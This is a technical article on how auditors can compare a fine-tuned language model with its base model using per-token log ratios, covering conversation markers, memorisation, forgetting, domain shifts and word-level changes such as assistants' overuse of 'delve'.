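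Other searches have turned up similarly trivial material. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes an automated search for the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. Its results included tabs that follow another tab, where the median difference in probability was 0.999, and references to illustrations in the metadata of HTML files. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens with the highest KL divergence between two models, they mostly found differences in formatting. These differences are real, but they can rank above more important ones. An auditor should read the passages before interpreting their scores, and report the median for the whole corpus alongside the extremes.

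### The markers of a conversation

Chat assistants read conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens marking the beginning and end of each turn. A model that has only been pretrained may never have seen these tokens. If so, that alone will make it differ from its chat version at those tokens.

End-of-turn markers can have a large effect on the average log ratio. Suppose the chat model gives such a marker a probability of 0.99, and the pretrained model gives it 0.000001. The log ratio for that marker is 13.8. Four such markers in a conversation of 100 tokens raise the average by 0.55, even if the two models give every other token the same probability.

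Even if an auditor leaves the markers out of the average, both models still read them, and the markers may disturb the base model's predictions of the ordinary words that follow. To check for this, the auditor can run the same conversation again with plain labels, such as "User" and "Assistant", in place of the markers. Both models must read the same version each time. If a difference between the models appears in both formats, the unfamiliar markers probably didn't cause it.

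Removing the markers altogether would be a mistake, however, because some of what a chat model has learned depends on them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed the internal activity of a small base model, Gemma 2 2B, into the upper layers of its chat version and measured how far the output moved from the chat model's normal output. When they restored the chat model's own activity only at the markers, this closed roughly half of the gap over the opening tokens of an answer. A comparison without markers could therefore miss much of what chat training did.

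The problem is much smaller when the base model is already an assistant, like the one in the hospital example, because both models were trained on the markers. It can return if the developer fine-tuned with a different conversation format, since only the fine-tuned model was trained on that format.

### Text from the training set

Text that the model saw during fine-tuning is a poor test of what it learned about a domain, because the model may have memorised particular passages. Training on a token raises its logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so the increase is largest for tokens the model predicts poorly, such as an unusual name or a date. Memorising these details from one article does little to help the model predict other articles.

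Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) measured the effect in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, while developing a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on news articles. Fine-tuning made tokens about 35% more likely in the training texts (an average log ratio of +0.30) and about 2% more likely in unseen texts from the same collection (+0.02). An auditor who used only training texts would have greatly overestimated how much better the model had become at predicting news.

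The test takes the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong and divides the total rise in log probability at those tokens by the total fall. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, the test identified 54% of the training texts after one pass through the data and 90% after three.

Memorisation was much weaker in models trained with low-rank adapters. At the same false-alarm rate, the test recognised 82.6% of the training texts for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, but only 1.5% for the same model with adapters, barely better than chance. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter setting, so an auditor cannot assume that every adapter is safe from memorisation.

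A high log ratio on a single passage does not prove that the passage was in the training set. In the news experiment, the unseen texts that the test misclassified as training texts had an average log ratio of +0.41, higher than the average for real training texts. They were short, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for all unseen texts, and the base model predicted them badly.

An auditor who wants to detect memorisation can use texts from the training set. To reconstruct their family trees, Ogawa and colleagues relied on models keeping a higher probability for their training examples. To find out whether a model has improved at predicting a domain, the auditor needs texts that the developer kept out of training. If the training set is secret, texts published after the fine-tuning are the safest choice.

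Text from the pretraining data is less of a problem. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* warns that models pretrained on the Pile probably predict its passages better than their general ability would suggest. A fine-tuned model and its base share the same pretraining, so most of this advantage should cancel out. It may not all cancel, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's memory of particular passages. The fine-tuned model would then look slightly worse on old web text than on new text of the same kind.

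## What does the comparison show about a change of domain?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new domain (a particular kind of text, such as court judgments, clinical notes or computer code). An auditor can check the result by measuring both models' loss on texts from that domain that the developer kept out of training. But a lower loss on those texts alone doesn't show whether the model improved on all text or only on this kind, or whether it became worse at anything else.

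### Four losses instead of two

The solution is to measure both models on general text as well, such as random web pages. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on court judgments and the average losses per token are as follows.

| Text | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Change in loss | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen judgments | 3.20 | 2.80 | −0.40 | −33% |
| General web text | 3.00 | 3.15 | +0.15 | +16% |

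A fall of 0.40 in loss multiplies perplexity by e^(−0.40), or 0.67, so perplexity drops from 24.5 to 16.4 on the judgments. On the web text it rises from 20.1 to 23.3.

The first row is evidence that the fine-tuned model predicts new judgments better, but it doesn't show what the model learned about them. The second row is evidence of forgetting, which researchers commonly measure as a rise in loss on general text. The two changes differ by 0.55, which shows that the improvement is specific to judgments or similar text. If the loss had fallen by 0.40 in both rows, the model would have become better at predicting text in general.

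Such a general improvement can have causes unrelated to the domain. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) reports that loss drops quickly when developers lower the learning rate, the size of each training step. A base model saved before this reduction may therefore improve on many kinds of text with any further training.

The contrast is not enough by itself, because it would also be 0.55 without any improvement in the model if the loss on judgments had stayed at 3.20 and the loss on web text had risen to 3.55. Comparing the two rows of a single model is also a mistake. The fine-tuned model has a lower loss on judgments than on web text, but this doesn't mean it is better at law than at other subjects, because some texts are easier to predict than others.

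### A German model trained on Goethe's *Faust*

Strobelt and colleagues used LMdiff to compare a German GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on both parts of *Faust*, Goethe's verse drama of 1808 and 1832. They expected the fine-tuned model to do better on other old literature, but the original model consistently did better on passages from books written between 1200 and 1900. They illustrate this with a passage from *Simplicius Simplicissimus*, a novel of 1668.

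They suggest this may be because the fine-tuned model overfitted to the style of *Faust*, because the other books come from periods too different from Goethe's, or because their language is too close to modern German for *Faust* to help. They did not report totals across the passages, so the finding is anecdotal.

Overfitting is plausible. LMdiff's description matches a model released by the digital library team of the Bavarian State Library, known as dbmdz. According to its *German GPT-2* model page, dbmdz trained the model for 100 passes through the two plays, which took about 12 minutes. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) found that models with a billion parameters began to overfit after roughly five passes through much larger domain collections. dbmdz also used an edition of *Faust* with normalised spelling. If the test passages kept their original spelling,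 that could be a fourth reason for the result.

The third reason is incomplete. If old German were close to modern German, training on *Faust* would have added little, but the original model would do better only if the training had also done some damage. Measuring that damage would have required testing both models on modern German too. Suppose the training had raised the loss by 0.50 on modern German but by only 0.10 on the novel of 1668. The original model would still predict the novel better, but the smaller rise would suggest that some of what the fine-tuned model learned from *Faust* was useful for older German.

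To tell the explanations apart, someone could repeat the training with a few scenes of *Faust* left out and save the model after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 passes. They could then run each saved model on the omitted scenes, modern German, and old books grouped by date and genre. Genre matters because *Faust* is mostly verse and *Simplicissimus* is mostly prose.

| Explanation | What the test should find if it is right |
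|---|---|
| Overfitting to *Faust* | Early versions do better than the original model on old books. Later versions do worse, and their loss on the missing scenes rises too. |
| Periods too different | The Faust model does better on verse dramas from around 1800, and its advantage shrinks as the books get further from that date. |
| Language too close to modern German | The original model already predicts old books about as well as modern books of the same genre. |

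In the last row, the base model's loss serves as a measure of how much the model still has to learn. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's perplexity on medical text in the same way to choose training material. Anyone repeating the comparison would also have to start from the right checkpoint. dbmdz fine-tuned the Faust model from version 1.0 of its German model, which its release notes (dbmdz, 2020) now list as an older version.

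### The losses in *Don't Stop Pretraining*

In an influential earlier study, *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) reported all four losses. They continued pretraining a model called RoBERTa on four domains, producing a separate model for each. RoBERTa predicts hidden words from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next word. Its losses are therefore not comparable with those of GPT-style models, but the before-and-after comparison works the same way.

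They measured loss on held-out documents, then trained the original and adapted models on two classification tasks per domain, such as identifying why one paper cites another. The task scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Domain | Loss on domain text | Loss on general text | Score, first task | Score, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 → 0.99 | 1.19 → 1.63 | 81.9 → 84.2 | 87.2 → 87.6 |
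| Computer science papers | 1.63 → 1.34 | 1.19 → 1.82 | 63.0 → 75.4 | 77.3 → 80.8 |
| News | 1.08 → 1.16 | 1.19 → 1.33 | 86.6 → 88.2 | 93.9 → 93.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 → 1.93 | 1.19 → 2.07 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 95.0 → 95.4 |

Task scores rose consistently in the same domains where the loss fell. All six scores in biomedicine, computer science and reviews went up. In news, where the loss rose slightly, one score stayed the same and the other rose by 1.6 points. But the score that rose varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 5.9), and on the validation data it fell from 84.0 to 79.1.

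The sizes of the changes match less closely. Loss fell most in biomedicine, but task scores rose most in computer science. Some of the smaller gains, such as the 1.4 points on the first review task, are within the variation between runs. With only four domains, the results support a rough association between loss and task scores, but they cannot be used to predict how many points a score will rise for a given fall in loss.

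Gururangan and colleagues also tested models adapted to an unrelated domain. These models scored lower than the ones adapted to the right domain on all eight tasks, and lower than the original RoBERTa on five. The gains therefore probably did not come simply from more training.

General loss rose in all four cases. In biomedicine it rose by more than the domain loss fell, yet both biomedical task scores improved. The size of the rise depends on what counts as general text. The sample here came from books, stories, Wikipedia and news. The computer science model's loss rose by 0.63 on this sample and by 0.84 on news alone, but by only 0.11 on biomedical papers, so an auditor who chose scientific papers as the general text would have found little forgetting.

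### How much general text does a model forget?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 domains, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. In some runs they mixed in up to 5% of text from the pretraining collection. For each run they recorded the loss on that collection at the point where the loss on unseen domain text was lowest. One formula fits the results closely:

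general loss after = general loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

D is the number of domain tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the proportion of pretraining text in the mix. The other constants differ by domain. With their published values, the formula gives the following increases in general loss for the smallest model after training on 30 million domain tokens.

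| Domain | No pretraining text mixed in | 1% pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| arXiv papers | +0.68 | +0.22 |
| Mathematics exercises | +1.82 | +0.12 |

Mixing in 1% of the old text greatly reduced forgetting and hardly affected the loss on the new domain. Larger models forgot less. For the largest one, the formula gives a rise of only 0.11 after training on arXiv papers without any pretraining text.

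The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 in all 12 domains, so part of the rise does not depend on the domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute this constant to the learning rate during fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of the slow final stage of pretraining. They would expect a similar rise even if training continued only on the old text. In the court judgments example, some of the 0.15 rise could therefore come from the training procedure rather than the legal material.

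The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model's pretraining data. Baek and colleagues pretrained billion-parameter models on general text, sometimes with a small share of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs mixed in, and then fine-tuned them on the same domain data. In chemistry, models pretrained on more chemistry data ended with a lower loss on both chemistry and general text. Baek and colleagues explain that a model unfamiliar with a domain needs more fine-tuning to adapt, which raises its loss on general text.

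Bethune and colleagues found more forgetting after training on domains unlike the pretraining text, but other factors also matter. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports how much the loss on educational web pages rose after fine-tuning small models on four datasets. The rise was usually largest after code or mathematics and smallest after music, even though Baek and colleagues describe the same music collection as very unlike web text. The rise also depended strongly on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes.

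The rise in loss on general text may be temporary. Wang and colleagues followed both losses throughout continued pretraining and describe three patterns for this loss: it can keep rising, rise and then partly recover, or rise and then fall below its original value. Full recovery is possible only if the base model had little pretraining or the new domain is similar to the original pretraining text. A single measurement early in training could therefore overstate the lasting damage.

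In extreme cases, average loss understates how much a model has changed. *TFGN* (2026) promotes an undisclosed method for preventing forgetting, but it also reports results for ordinary training. A model with 355 million parameters trained on prose, then on Python code, mathematics, biomedical text and Chinese. Its perplexity on Python fell from 18.44 to 2.80 during the Python stage. By the end of the Chinese stage, its perplexity on prose had risen from 33.79 to 89.83. A larger model, after training on Python, continued an English sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with code. Both models started from random weights and trained on relatively little text, so established models are probably less prone to such forgetting.

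### Format, style, subject and boilerplate

Loss on court judgments may fall because the model has learned more law, but it may also fall because the model has learned the format (such as paragraph numbers and citations), the formal style, or the boilerplate that courts repeat almost word for word. In *Retro-li* (2024), six minutes of fine-tuning brought a small model's perplexity on contracts down to about 17, while perplexity on six other collections ended between 40 and 82. The paper attributes the low figure to the repetitiveness of contracts.

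An auditor can separate some of these causes by labelling every token in the reference text by kind and averaging the loss for each kind. The invented figures below break down the fall from 3.20 to 2.80 by kind of token.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and citation format | 10% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
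| Boilerplate | 10% | 2.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Legal terms outside boilerplate | 20% | 4.70 | 4.40 | 0.06 |
| All other words | 60% | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.06 |

Each kind of token's contribution to the improvement is its fall in loss multiplied by its share of the text. Layout and boilerplate make up a fifth of the tokens but account for 70% of the improvement, while legal terms account for only 15%.

The labels should apply to positions in the text, not to words, because "court" may be part of a stock phrase in one sentence and not in the next. Software can label a long string of words as boilerplate if it recurs across many judgments. The auditor should set the labeling rules before looking at the differences between the models, to avoid choosing categories that fit the result.

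Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, show how much grouping results by token can change their interpretation. They continued training several models on individual subject areas. Perplexity on unseen text from the same area always fell for scientific papers but tended to rise for Wikipedia, which was more similar to the pretraining data. When they grouped one model's results by token, most of the rise came from a few tokens, such as line breaks. Judged by the average alone, the model would have seemed to get worse at the subject.

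Style and subject both affect ordinary words, so changing the reference text separates them better than sorting tokens does. Newspaper reports of court rulings have a legal subject without the style of a judgment, while formal administrative decisions about fishing quotas, for example, have a similar style but a different subject. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on the decisions but not on the newspaper reports, the model has probably learned style more than law.

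There are reasons to expect format and style to change first. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that fine-tuning can teach a new syntax with relatively few examples while leaving existing factual knowledge largely intact. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) found a similar order when they trained eight Qwen chat models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and merged each trained model with its original to preserve conversational skills.

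The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the adapted and original models' output distributions reached 90% of its final change after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. Accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion tokens to reach the same point, and another model's preference for the adapted answers took 1.7 billion. That model's ratings of clarity and helpfulness levelled off before its ratings of factual accuracy. The difference in speed between preference and multiple-choice accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), since only six models allowed the comparison.

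Apparent forgetting can also be partly a change in answer format. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three chat models fine-tuned on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. On a reasoning test, the share of answers that the scoring software could not extract rose from 6% to 45%. A multiple-choice test scored by the probabilities of the options showed much less damage, so the models had lost less knowledge than their written answers suggested.

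In *When to Review* (2026), continued pretraining nearly tripled a chat model's perplexity on short factual statements. The paper interprets this as forgetting, but perplexity rose about as much for facts that had changed as for facts that had not. The model may have forgotten the facts, or it may now assign a lower probability to the clipped form of the statements. Measuring perplexity on the same facts written as full sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

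## Which words has the fine-tuned model learned to expect?

Ranking individual words can reveal changes that the auditor did not anticipate, because it doesn't require choosing kinds of token in advance, such as layout or legal terms, as averaging the loss over them does. The auditor takes the log ratio at every position in the reference text, groups the positions by word, and ranks the words by how much likelier they became.

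### Building a word list

Many tokens are only parts of words. To list whole words instead of fragments, the auditor first has to join the tokens of each word and add up their log ratios. If "plaintiff" consists of "plaint" and "iff", with log ratios of +0.9 and +0.1, the whole word has a log ratio of +1.0.

The auditor also has to decide which forms count as the same word. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare how often two models use each word, and they group words by dictionary form and part of speech. "Delve" and "delves" then count together, while "run" as a verb stays separate from "run" as a noun. The same grouping works for log ratios:

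average log ratio of a word = (1/n) × sum of the log ratios at its n occurrences

An average over a few occurrences is unreliable. Suppose fine-tuning had no effect on 5,000 words, but the log ratios at single positions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. If each word occurs three times, the highest of the 5,000 averages will be about +3.2, as if that word had become 24 times as likely. If each word occurs 100 times, the highest will be only about +0.55. A minimum count keeps words from reaching the top of the list by chance. A minimum number of documents also helps, because ten occurrences in one article are not independent evidence.

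Fine-tuning can also raise the log probability of a rare word more than that of a frequent one. A word with a probability of 0.5 under the base model can gain at most 0.69 nats, while a word with a probability of 0.0001 can gain several. To correct for this, the auditor can subtract from each word's log ratio the median log ratio of words that are about equally frequent. The figures below are invented.

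| Word | Average log ratio | Median for equally frequent words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| plaintiff | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| court | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| the | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

"Plaintiff" rose more than "court", but rare words typically rise by most of the amount that "plaintiff" did. Frequency is an imperfect guide to how predictable a word is. "York" is fairly rare but easy to predict after "New". Matching words by their average loss under the base model would be more exact.

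A list like this includes only words that occur in the reference text. Kocher and colleagues count boosted tokens on unrelated text, so their counts can include other words.

### What a raised word can mean

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "motion", on average, five times the probability the base model does where the word occurs in a set of court judgments. Fine-tuning may have raised the word's probability in every context, for example from 0.01 to 0.05 after "The judge read the" and from 0.000001 to 0.000005 after "She watered the". Such a general increase does not require any knowledge of courts.

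Alternatively, the model may have learned to expect the word only where it fits. The probability after "The judge read the" rises from 0.01 to 0.05 as before, but after "She watered the" it stays at 0.000001. This is better evidence that the model has learned something about legal writing, though it may have learned only stock phrases.

A word can also move up the list merely because the model repeats it from earlier in the text. Take a court judgment about a ship called the *Halcyon*. When the name first appears, both models give it a probability of 0.0001. Later, after "The crew abandoned the", the base model gives "Halcyon" a probability of 0.10 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.50. Over many mentions, the name will climb high up the list because the fine-tuned model is more likely to reuse names, even though it has learned nothing new about the ship.

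Measuring the word in different places can tell these cases apart.

| Where the auditor measures the word's probability | Expected everywhere | Expected where it belongs | Repeated from earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its first mention in a document | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| At later mentions | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Where a different word stands, before any mention | Rises | Little change | Little change |

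The auditor can check a name further by changing "Halcyon" to "Meridian" throughout the judgment and running both models again. If "Meridian" shows the same rise, the fine-tuned model is copying the name from earlier in the judgment.

At least one published list includes a word because the fine-tuned model repeated it from the text it was given. Juzek and Ward found that when Llama 3.2 Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and its base model both continued medical abstracts, the chat model used "underscore" 29 times as often and "radar" 27 times as often. Several abstracts in the sample were about radar, and the chat model repeated the word in its continuations while the base model did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that a larger sample could improve the results. It would reduce the effect of any single topic, but it would not solve the problem if the chat model generally repeats topic words more.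 Excluding words that already appear in the given text would address this more directly.

### BLEU, "attention" and "Transformer"

Strobelt and colleagues used LMdiff to compare GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned only on papers about natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling human language. Both models read the abstract of a paper from that field. The fine-tuned model tended to assign higher probabilities to the abstract's technical terms, such as "BLEU", a score for machine translations, and "attention", a mechanism that lets a network draw on other parts of a text. But the original GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to the names of languages and to "Transformer", the network design on which GPT-2 is based.

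The result is surprising because papers on translation mention languages constantly. Strobelt and colleagues propose investigating further what causes the pattern and whether it holds in other contexts. The explanations below are hypotheses that nobody appears to have tested on these two models.

The fine-tuned model may expect a language name more strongly but be less sure which one. Suppose the base model gives "German" a probability of 0.30 and all other languages together 0.10, while the fine-tuned model gives "German" 0.20 and the others 0.60. The log ratio for "German" is then −0.41, even though the total probability of a language name has doubled from 0.40 to 0.80. To test for this, an auditor would add up the probabilities of all language names at each position under each model. They could do the same for "Transformer" with a list of network designs.

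The same pattern could appear if the fine-tuned model is worse at copying from earlier text. An abstract often repeats the name of its method and the languages it studies, and the original GPT-2 may be better at predicting these repeats. One piece of evidence is that GPT-2 predicted repetitive strings much better than another version fine-tuned on scientific papers did. If copying is the cause, the fine-tuned model should do worse than GPT-2 on later mentions of a name but not on the first.

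The fine-tuned model may expect "Transformer" less for reasons that don't explain the language names. The design dates from 2017, so a training set made up mostly of older papers would have taught the model to expect older designs in the same places. Anyone with the training papers could check their dates and count the word. The fine-tuned model may also have moved probability from "Transformer" to the lower-case "transformer", which an auditor could check by adding the probabilities of the two spellings in each model.

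The choice of measure may also exaggerate the effect. LMdiff coloured this abstract by difference in probability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would look the same as a fall from 0.11 to 0.01, though the second is far larger in proportion. A single abstract also contains only a handful of language names, so before testing any cause, it would make sense to run both models on several hundred abstracts that neither had seen to check whether the pattern holds.

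### Shifted words after medical training

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, published word lists for models they had trained further on medical or mathematical text. Their method, also called ADEPT, copies the few layers that matter least for general text and trains only the copies. They compared it with ordinary continued pretraining, which adjusts all the weights.

They built the word lists from the text of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. At each position, they took the fine-tuned model's most likely next token and looked up its rank in the base model. They called the position unshifted if that rank was first, marginal if it was second or third, and shifted if it was lower. The procedure comes from Lin and colleagues' 2024 study of chat models.

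| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ADEPT | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
| Medicine, all weights | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |
| Mathematics, ADEPT | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |
| Mathematics, all weights | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |

The medical analysis of ADEPT covered 645,496 tokens, so about 14,000 of them shifted. The most prominent included "prescription", "diagnosis", "arthritis", "tumor" and "therapy". After ordinary medical training, the top of the list was much less medical and included "CIF", "Registered", "median" and the marker that ends a turn in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ADEPT adds medical knowledge while disturbing the rest of the model less.

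Both the shares and the test scores support the part about disturbance. Ordinary medical training lowered MMLU accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points in all four base models tested, while ADEPT kept it within 0.3 points of the original. Some of the extra shifted positions after ordinary training may therefore reflect damage.

The word lists are weaker evidence that the models learned medicine. They contain the words the trained model would have put at each position, correct or not. MMLU also includes medical questions, where "diagnosis" is a likely word for any model. The mathematics list contains "quantum" and "physics", which suggests that the subjects of the questions influence which words appear. Counting the same words at unshifted positions would help an auditor check this, because "diagnosis" is weak evidence if it is just as common there.

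The ranking within the lists has a problem too. Zhang and colleagues scored each shifted token by the ratio of its base rank to its trained rank. Each of these tokens was the trained model's top choice, so its trained rank is always 1 and its score equals its base rank. A token that the base model ranked 5,000th scores 5,000, while "therapy" scores 4 each time it rises from fourth place. The procedure as described sets no minimum for how often a token must appear, so a few odd positions could dominate the list, which may partly explain entries such as "CIF".

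### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*The Imitation Game*, a September 2026 study with the same lead author, applied the procedure to models trained in two ways. The researchers rewrote programming problems as everyday stories that a model has to reason through. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning that made eight attempts at each problem and rewarded correct answers. They then looked for shifted tokens on their reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

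Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted, with 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The words differed as well:

| Training | Examples of shifted words |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | requested, allowed, sequence, algorithm, grid, pairs, simplified, input, output |
| Reinforcement learning | count, sum, total, number, operation, configuration, constant, determined, original, real |

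The researchers infer that supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the models how to phrase and present solutions, while reinforcement learning adjusted how they calculate and reason.

The split between style and reasoning words is imprecise. "Algorithm", "sequence" and "pairs" have as much to do with calculation as "original" and "real" do. The researchers sorted the words after they knew which training had produced them, and the split would be more convincing if people who did not know each word's source had made it. The list for reinforcement learning is also based on only about 2,000 positions in every million, compared with 55,000 for supervised fine-tuning.

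The difference in shares is large, but the type of training may not be the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning ran for about 1,500 steps and reinforcement learning for 190, at a fifth of the learning rate. Reinforcement learning also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A different model wrote the story solutions used for supervised fine-tuning, so the trained model had to adopt unfamiliar wording. In reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own answers, and most of their words were likely from the start.

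A fairer comparison would use supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and stop both kinds of training at the same KL divergence from the base model. If "requested" and "allowed" then disappeared from the supervised list, they would have come from the wording of the solutions.

### "Delve" and the favourite words of assistants

Some words have become far more common in scientific writing since chat assistants appeared. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 of them, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Each became much more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and ChatGPT-3.5 used each more often than human authors did. A popular explanation is that the model learned to use these words from human feedback, because the people who rated answers during training may have preferred those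 that contained them.

ChatGPT's base model was not available, so Juzek and Ward used the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They gave both versions the same texts, 10,000 human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. They measured what they call per-word entropy and interpreted lower values as less surprise.

| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
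| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The chat model's value was clearly lower on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human-written ones, while the base model's value hardly differed between the two. Juzek and Ward conclude that fine-tuning and human feedback may contribute to the overuse. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gap to the 21 words, because ChatGPT's prose differs from human prose in many other ways.

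The formula printed in the paper weights each log probability by the probability itself, as entropy does, so it is not the average loss. A model can have low entropy while expecting the wrong word. An auditor could address the question more directly with a word list, by checking whether "delve" and the other 20 words have higher log ratios than equally frequent words around them in the same abstracts.

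The 2025 study by Juzek and Ward compares individual words, but in text the models generated rather than on a fixed text. They gave Llama 3.2 Base and Instruct the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and counted the words in the continuations, about two million per model. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. The exact ratio means little because Base used the word only once or twice, but Instruct used it more than a hundred times, so the increase is clear. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's continuations than in the human-written second halves.

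This is strong evidence that something in the training of Llama's chat version favours these words. That training included instruction tuning and safety training as well as human feedback, so the evidence does not show that human feedback is responsible. Juzek and Ward considered human feedback the most plausible cause and tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. After exclusions, they picked the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

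Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, but they tested whether it differs from zero instead of from 0.5, which would mean no preference. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 0.5, which is not significant. In pairs where one version contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

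The experiment also provides no evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or another well-known AI word. Their 2024 experiment did include "delve", but the results were inconclusive. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) nevertheless says they concluded that preference tuning is the most likely origin of words such as "delve".

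Models with published checkpoints for each training stage allow a better test. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers and followed a few through their training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular choice among all models rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, the largest increase at any stage. Part of this increase came from learning to answer questions at all. When asked to pick a word, the base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The word appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and later training on preferences and rewards reduced its share to 7% and then 2%. Two smaller models never produced it. This example covers one answer from one model, not style in running text, but it shows that a model can acquire a favourite word before any preference training.

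The same-text comparison suits such checkpoints well, because log ratios add up across stages:

log (p_final / p_base) = log (p_supervised / p_base) + log (p_preference / p_supervised) + log (p_final / p_preference)

In an invented example, "delve" has a total log ratio of +1.7 on human abstracts: +1.2 from supervised fine-tuning, +0.6 from preference training and −0.1 from a final stage of reinforcement learning. To credit human feedback, the auditor would still need to know that people had judged the answers, since developers often use another model for this.

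Results from open models may not carry over to commercial assistants. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that human feedback is probably the main cause of another habit, correcting an idea that nobody had proposed ("not X but Y"), but acknowledges making no comparison with a base model. *Not X, but When* (2026) tested a similar construction in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 times for human writers. Ten of twelve open checkpoints, including some with preference training, used it less than 0.5 times.

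Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) warn in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that recent base models such as Llama may have learned from text that other models wrote. If a base model already favours "delve" for this reason, comparing it with its chat version will understate how far assistants have moved from human usage. As an older reference point, Milička and colleagues used davinci-002, which they consider relatively free of such text.

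## Where in a text do the changes fall, and do they explain the change in performance?

A word list pools changes from many places in a text, so it doesn't show where they occurred. Position matters because changing the first word of an answer can alter everything after it, even where the two models would otherwise behave alike. Researchers first measured how much two models differ at each position of an answer. Later they swapped tokens between the models to see which differences affect performance.

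### Shifted positions in chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced the sorting of token positions into unshifted, marginal and shifted that ADEPT later borrowed. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, always picking its most likely token. They then ran its base model, Llama-2-7b, on each request and answer to see how highly it ranked each token of the answer. A position counted as shifted if the base model ranked the token below third.

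On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues report that 5 to 7% of positions shifted in three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, slightly less than the 7.8% that fell outside the top three in these averages. One pair was Llama-2 and its chat version, whose training included human feedback. The other two chat models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning, but the words that often shifted were similar to those in Llama-2's chat version.

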